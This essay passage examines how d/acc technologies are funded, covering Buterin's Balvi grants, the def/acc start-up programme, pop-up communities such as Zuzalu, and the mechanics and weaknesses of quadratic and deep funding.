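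The Maryland grant is the best documented. Donald Milton, who leads the work, studies how respiratory viruses spread. The main experiment is a randomized trial with volunteers in a hotel, where removing or killing the virus in the air should reduce infections only if the virus travels through the air. Maryland Today's *Record-breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* describes four more projects, which aim to improve the lamps' design, train installers, test the lamps in restaurants, and study what would make the public accept them. Part of the last project is conducted through Black barbershops and hair salons. Milton says the lamps can kill half the airborne germs in a room every two minutes, which is equivalent to about 21 air changes an hour. The bedroom filters in the English care-home trial added fewer than two air changes an hour.

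The San Diego gift set up an institute to study questions such as how humidity and temperature affect a microbe's survival in the air, according to UC San Diego. The University of Minnesota's *ME Professor Chris Hogan Part of $15M Donation for Research* says the institute aims to make its findings available without barriers. The Patient-Led Research Collaborative put $2 million of its grant into a research fund run by patients, according to its *Balvi Funding Press Release* (2022). The fund decentralizes the choice of research as well as access to the results, whereas an open-source licence decentralizes only access.

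Balvi also funded PopVax, an mRNA vaccine company in Hyderabad, but the size of the grant isn't in the public reports. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* reported in March 2026 that the company's Covid vaccine was heading for clinical trials in Australia. Buterin presented the vaccine as d/acc in practice, because an open vaccine lets people everywhere take part in making and understanding it.

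### The ether he set aside in 2026

Buterin's next large commitment was to computing. On 30 January 2026 he said he had withdrawn 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on an open-source, secure and verifiable "full stack" of software and hardware. He called this his "own share of the austerity", because the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, was concentrating its spending on the core of the network.

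Vitalik Buterin had sold 17,196 ether since the start of February for about $35 million when The Block published *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation*. He had sold 5 per cent more ether than planned but raised 22 per cent less money, because the price had fallen. Blockchain records don't show what he will spend the money on. His smaller gifts to two encrypted messaging services, Session and SimpleX, are easier to trace. He sent each service 128 ether in November 2025, and the two gifts were worth roughly $760,000 together.

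### Founders and the def/acc programme

Investment, as well as gifts, can fund defensive technology. Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneurs First, a London company that finds promising people and helps them start businesses. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a programme on "defensive acceleration" and recommended both Buterin's essay and Nielsen's notes. He writes that people can respond to a dangerous technology by trying to "blunt the spear" through bans or regulation, or to "strengthen the shield". He thinks better defences bring benefits with almost no downside, whatever one thinks of regulation.

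Participants joined by September 2024 and received a stipend for 12 weeks while they looked for co-founders and ideas. Entrepreneurs First could then invest $125,000 for 8 per cent of a company. It added another $125,000 for shares to be issued later, on terms as good as any other early investor's. Microsoft offered the companies up to $350,000 in cloud computing credit. Clifford's advisers included a former head of Google, a co-founder of Anthropic and the former chair of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce.

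Clifford leaves out a large part of Buterin's idea. In his announcement, he asks for products that protect people, including tools for governments to use against terrorists, but he doesn't ask for them to be open or decentralized. A secret vaccine recipe or a closed missile defense system could qualify. Investors have a good reason to leave this condition out, since a company that gives away its main product is harder to sell.

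It is hard to tell what the programme produced. Clifford, who now works at Anthropic, confirms that he ran it in 2024. *Hacking away at p(doom)*, an account by two former interns, Prince and Josh, says that the programme created companies building defensive technologies but names none. The start-ups that Entrepreneurs First listed for investors in April 2025 include firms working on cybersecurity and counter-drone robotics, as well as ones making video adverts and managing holiday lets. The list doesn't show which came through def/acc.

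The interns describe in detail a 12-hour contest they ran for about a dozen teams, which Clifford opened. Every entry had to contribute to AI safety and be capable of growing into a business that venture investors would back. They argue that people in AI safety think hard about the direction of their work but too little about its scale, and that start-ups can draw on far more money than donors have. They name several other backers of for-profit safety companies, including Seldon Lab, Catalyze Impact and Fifty Years. Their argument is persuasive for security software, which companies will buy, but much less so for cleaner air in a school that has no money.

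### Devcon, Zuzalu and the temporary towns

The d/acc day at Devcon in November 2024 mainly helped people in the field meet. Buterin writes that people who had worked on these technologies for years were becoming aware of each other, but he was judging his own event and doesn't name a project that began there. At the next Devcon, two years later in Mumbai, his keynote was about AI's effects on computer security.

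At Zuzalu, about 200 people lived together on the coast of Montenegro for two months in 2023 and held sessions on cryptography, longevity, AI and new forms of government. Participants were the first users of Zupass. They also put their forecasts for advanced AI on a shared chart, which Buterin later used to show how widely people's expectations differ.

Other people then organized gatherings on the same model. Vitalia, in the Honduran charter city of Próspera, focused on life extension. Edge City has held month-long gatherings in several countries. At the one in Chiang Mai, Thailand, residents used Cursive, an app that finds the interests two people share without revealing the rest of either person's list. It does this with fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data. Buterin worried about the foundations of this method in late 2026.

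Buterin sees these communities as test beds. Many info and bio defences work on groups, so one volunteer can't test them. A town of a few hundred people who like new technology can adopt a tool in a week, which helps find faults early. But the residents are unusually technical and can afford to spend a month or two away from home. An identity app that works for them might not work for a pensioner with an old phone.

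### Why open projects struggle to earn money

Buterin considers public-goods funding essential to d/acc because reducing central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". A drug maker, for example, can charge a high price while its patent keeps others from copying the drug, and the owner of a social network can sell advertising because its users can't easily take their contacts elsewhere. If anyone could make the drug, or users could move freely, the company would lose that advantage.

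Some open projects make money, for instance by selling hardware or support, and he says several Balvi grantees are building successful open-source businesses. But as of January 2025, the leading projects in most d/acc fields were still proprietary. He thinks being proprietary reduces public trust in them and draws attention to which team will win, when what matters is whether the technology arrives in time.

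He takes two objections to public-goods funding seriously. Governments have used the idea of public goods to justify heavy-handed central planning, and donors tend to reward whatever sounds good, along with insiders who know how to win favor. He has tried to answer these objections by designing funding rules that leave as little as possible to a committee.

### Quadratic funding

The best known of these rules is quadratic funding, which Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. Donors give to the projects they like, and a sponsor tops up the gifts from a matching pot. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the gifts to one project, its total F should be:

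F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

A hundred gifts of $1 produce (100 × 1)² = $10,000. A single gift of $100 produces 10² = $100, so the sponsor adds nothing. The rule treats a large number of donors as evidence that many people benefit.

The square roots make each donor take account of the benefit to everybody else. Suppose V(F) is what a project with total funding F is worth to one person. Society should keep adding money until the last dollar produces one dollar of total benefit, which happens when all the donors' slopes V′(F) add up to 1. Under the formula, each extra dollar from someone who has given c raises F by √F/√c, for small gifts. That donor will stop giving when V′(F) × √F/√c = 1, or V′(F) = √c/√F. Summed over all donors, this gives (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)/√F, which the formula makes exactly 1. In the example with 100 gifts of $1, one more cent from any donor adds about a dollar to the project.

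The proof assumes that the sponsor can pay the full amount the formula gives. In practice the pot is fixed, so the sponsor scales all the matches down in proportion. The table shows three projects that have each raised $100 from donors and share a pot of $5,000.

| Gifts | Total under the formula | Match before scaling | Match from the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,024 |
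| 25 of $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $976 |
| 1 of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

The proof no longer holds once matches are scaled, because every extra gift then takes matching money from other projects. Fake accounts are a worse problem. If the donor in the last row splits the $100 among 100 invented people, that project's match rises from nothing to $2,230, and the match for the honest project in the first row falls to the same amount. Someone who donates to their own project this way makes a large profit.

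Gitcoin has used the method since 2019 and had distributed more than $60 million by 2024, much of it to open-source software around Ethereum. The money paid for work that had no other obvious source of income. Gitcoin has had to fight fake accounts throughout, so it asks donors for evidence that they are real people. It has also adopted a version of the funding formula that gives less weight to donors who tend to back the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable but also penalizes real communities whose members agree on what to fund. In 2025 Gitcoin closed the unit that built its grant software, after the unit failed to cover its costs.

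Critics also call quadratic funding a popularity contest, and Buterin agrees. Projects have to campaign hard, and donors favour visible applications over the obscure components those applications depend on. He mentions retroactive funding, which the Ethereum-based network Optimism uses to reward projects for what they have already achieved. A small group of expert "badge holders" decides who gets the money. They are harder to sway with publicity, but projects benefit more from knowing them personally.

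### Deep funding

Deep funding is Buterin's own attempt to fix this. Jurors compare projects in pairs, but comparing every pair among 100 projects would take 4,950 questions, so they answer only a small random sample and competing AI models fill in the rest. Deep funding links the answers in a dependency graph, a map of which projects contributed to which others, so that credit can pass from a visible application to the hidden parts it relies on.

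The jurors' answers then determine how much weight each model gets. Suppose that an application relies on three software libraries, A, B and C. Jurors have said that B was worth twice as much as A, and C three times as much as B. Two models have divided the credit as follows:

| | A | B | C | B compared with A | C compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors | – | – | – | 2 times | 3 times |
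| Model 1 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2 times | 1 time |
| Model 2 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 time | 8 times |
| Equal mix of both | 15% | 25% | 60% | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |

Model 1 is badly wrong about one comparison and Model 2 about both, but the mix is fairly close each time. Deep funding searches for the mix that best fits the jurors' answers and pays out according to it. Buterin describes the models as the engine and the humans as the steering wheel. Each juror gets only a few questions, so they can think about them for a long time, and bribing one juror has little effect.

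The first trial, which Buterin backed with $250,000, concerned the open-source software that Ethereum depends on. Contestants entered models to predict how jurors would divide the credit. A contest like this can show that a model predicts jurors well, but not that the jurors are right, and experts may disagree about which of two libraries mattered more. Download counts might also predict the jurors' answers quite well, in which case popularity would again influence who gets funded. Quadratic funding has been used for real payments for years, and deep funding needs a similar record before anyone uses it to allocate a vaccine budget. Software is also the easiest case because programs list the components they use, while nobody keeps such a list for a clean-air campaign.

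### The money by domain

| Domain | Traceable money | What the essays stress |
|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | No named grant, apart from relief for Ukraine | Resilient infrastructure, "most underrated" in the domain |
| Bio | $65.2 million in seven grants | Clean air, early detection and open vaccines |
| Cyber | About $0.8 million for two messengers, and some $35 million raised for open software and hardware | Formal verification, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs |
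| Info | No named grant | Community Notes, prediction markets and wallet warnings |

These figures cover only Buterin's own money, and they have large gaps. About $125 million of what CryptoRelief sent him can't be matched to a named grant here, and some of the ether may go to health projects, which his idea of verifiable technology includes. The investments by Entrepreneurs First can't be assigned to a domain.

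Even so, the table suggests that the money's origins shaped the spending more than the essays did. CryptoRelief raised its funds for Covid, so Balvi spent them on Covid. Half of the traceable bio money, $33 million, went to Long Covid, which calls for treatment more than defence. Another $24.4 million went to airborne transmission and ultraviolet light, in line with the essays' emphasis on clean air. Open vaccines, the centrepiece of the 2023 pipeline, account for only $2.5 million, though the missing PopVax grant could change that considerably.

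Some rows may be empty because the work is already paid for in other ways. X pays for Community Notes, traders pay for prediction markets, and solar panels sell without philanthropy. A donor who wants to add something should fund work that nobody else will. By that standard, the most obvious gap is the lack of a grant for local food production or independent village power, given what Buterin says about supply chains.

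Funders outside the movement also spend far more on some of the same technologies. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic fund formerly called Open Philanthropy, began working in this area five years before Covid, and its work includes affordable respiratory protection, according to its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page. Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the page gives a total of more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, about four times the traceable bio funding from Buterin's funds. Only a small part of the money behind d/acc technologies therefore carries the d/acc label.

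### One donor, one industry and a loose label

d/acc depends heavily on Buterin's money, which is awkward for a programme meant to spread power widely. If he loses interest or the price of ether falls, grants may stop, and researchers who want his money have a reason to study what interests him. The best reply is that other funders have joined some of the projects. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, is paying $15 million for the larger study that includes Milton's hotel trial. The Chan Soon-Shiong Family Foundation committed further money alongside the first Long Covid grant, according to Solve M.E.'s *$15 Million Long Covid Research Venture Has Roots in Solve M.E*. A single donor can also act quickly on ideas that a committee would reject.

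Quadratic and deep funding would let more people share in funding decisions, but they wouldn't end the dependence on donors, because both are rules for dividing money that someone has to provide. So far, people and organizations that grew rich from cryptocurrency have funded most of Gitcoin's pools.

This raises the suspicion that d/acc is a respectable cover for the crypto industry. Buterin openly calls d/acc an extension of crypto's values to other technologies and argues that both need many of the same things, such as formal verification and secure hardware. The industry would also gain from being associated with vaccines rather than speculation. But none of the seven grants in the table paid for a blockchain project, which is good evidence against the suspicion in Balvi's case. The ether from 2026 will be a harder test, because money for "verifiable" software could easily go to Ethereum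 companies.

Anyone can use the d/acc label. Buterin has complained about people who call themselves d/acc while working on offence, and in *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, Leong raises a similar but milder concern about Entrepreneurs First's def/acc programme. Leong expects the programme to produce a wide variety of start-ups, some of which may reduce the risk of human extinction. Others might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic software, which generally wouldn't increase that risk but might not reduce it either.

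Clifford could fairly answer that he never promised to work only on extinction, and that better diagnosis is worth having anyway. But donors and employees may be misled if they take the name as a guarantee. Balvi's open-source condition protects them better than the name does, because outsiders can check whether a project has published its research.
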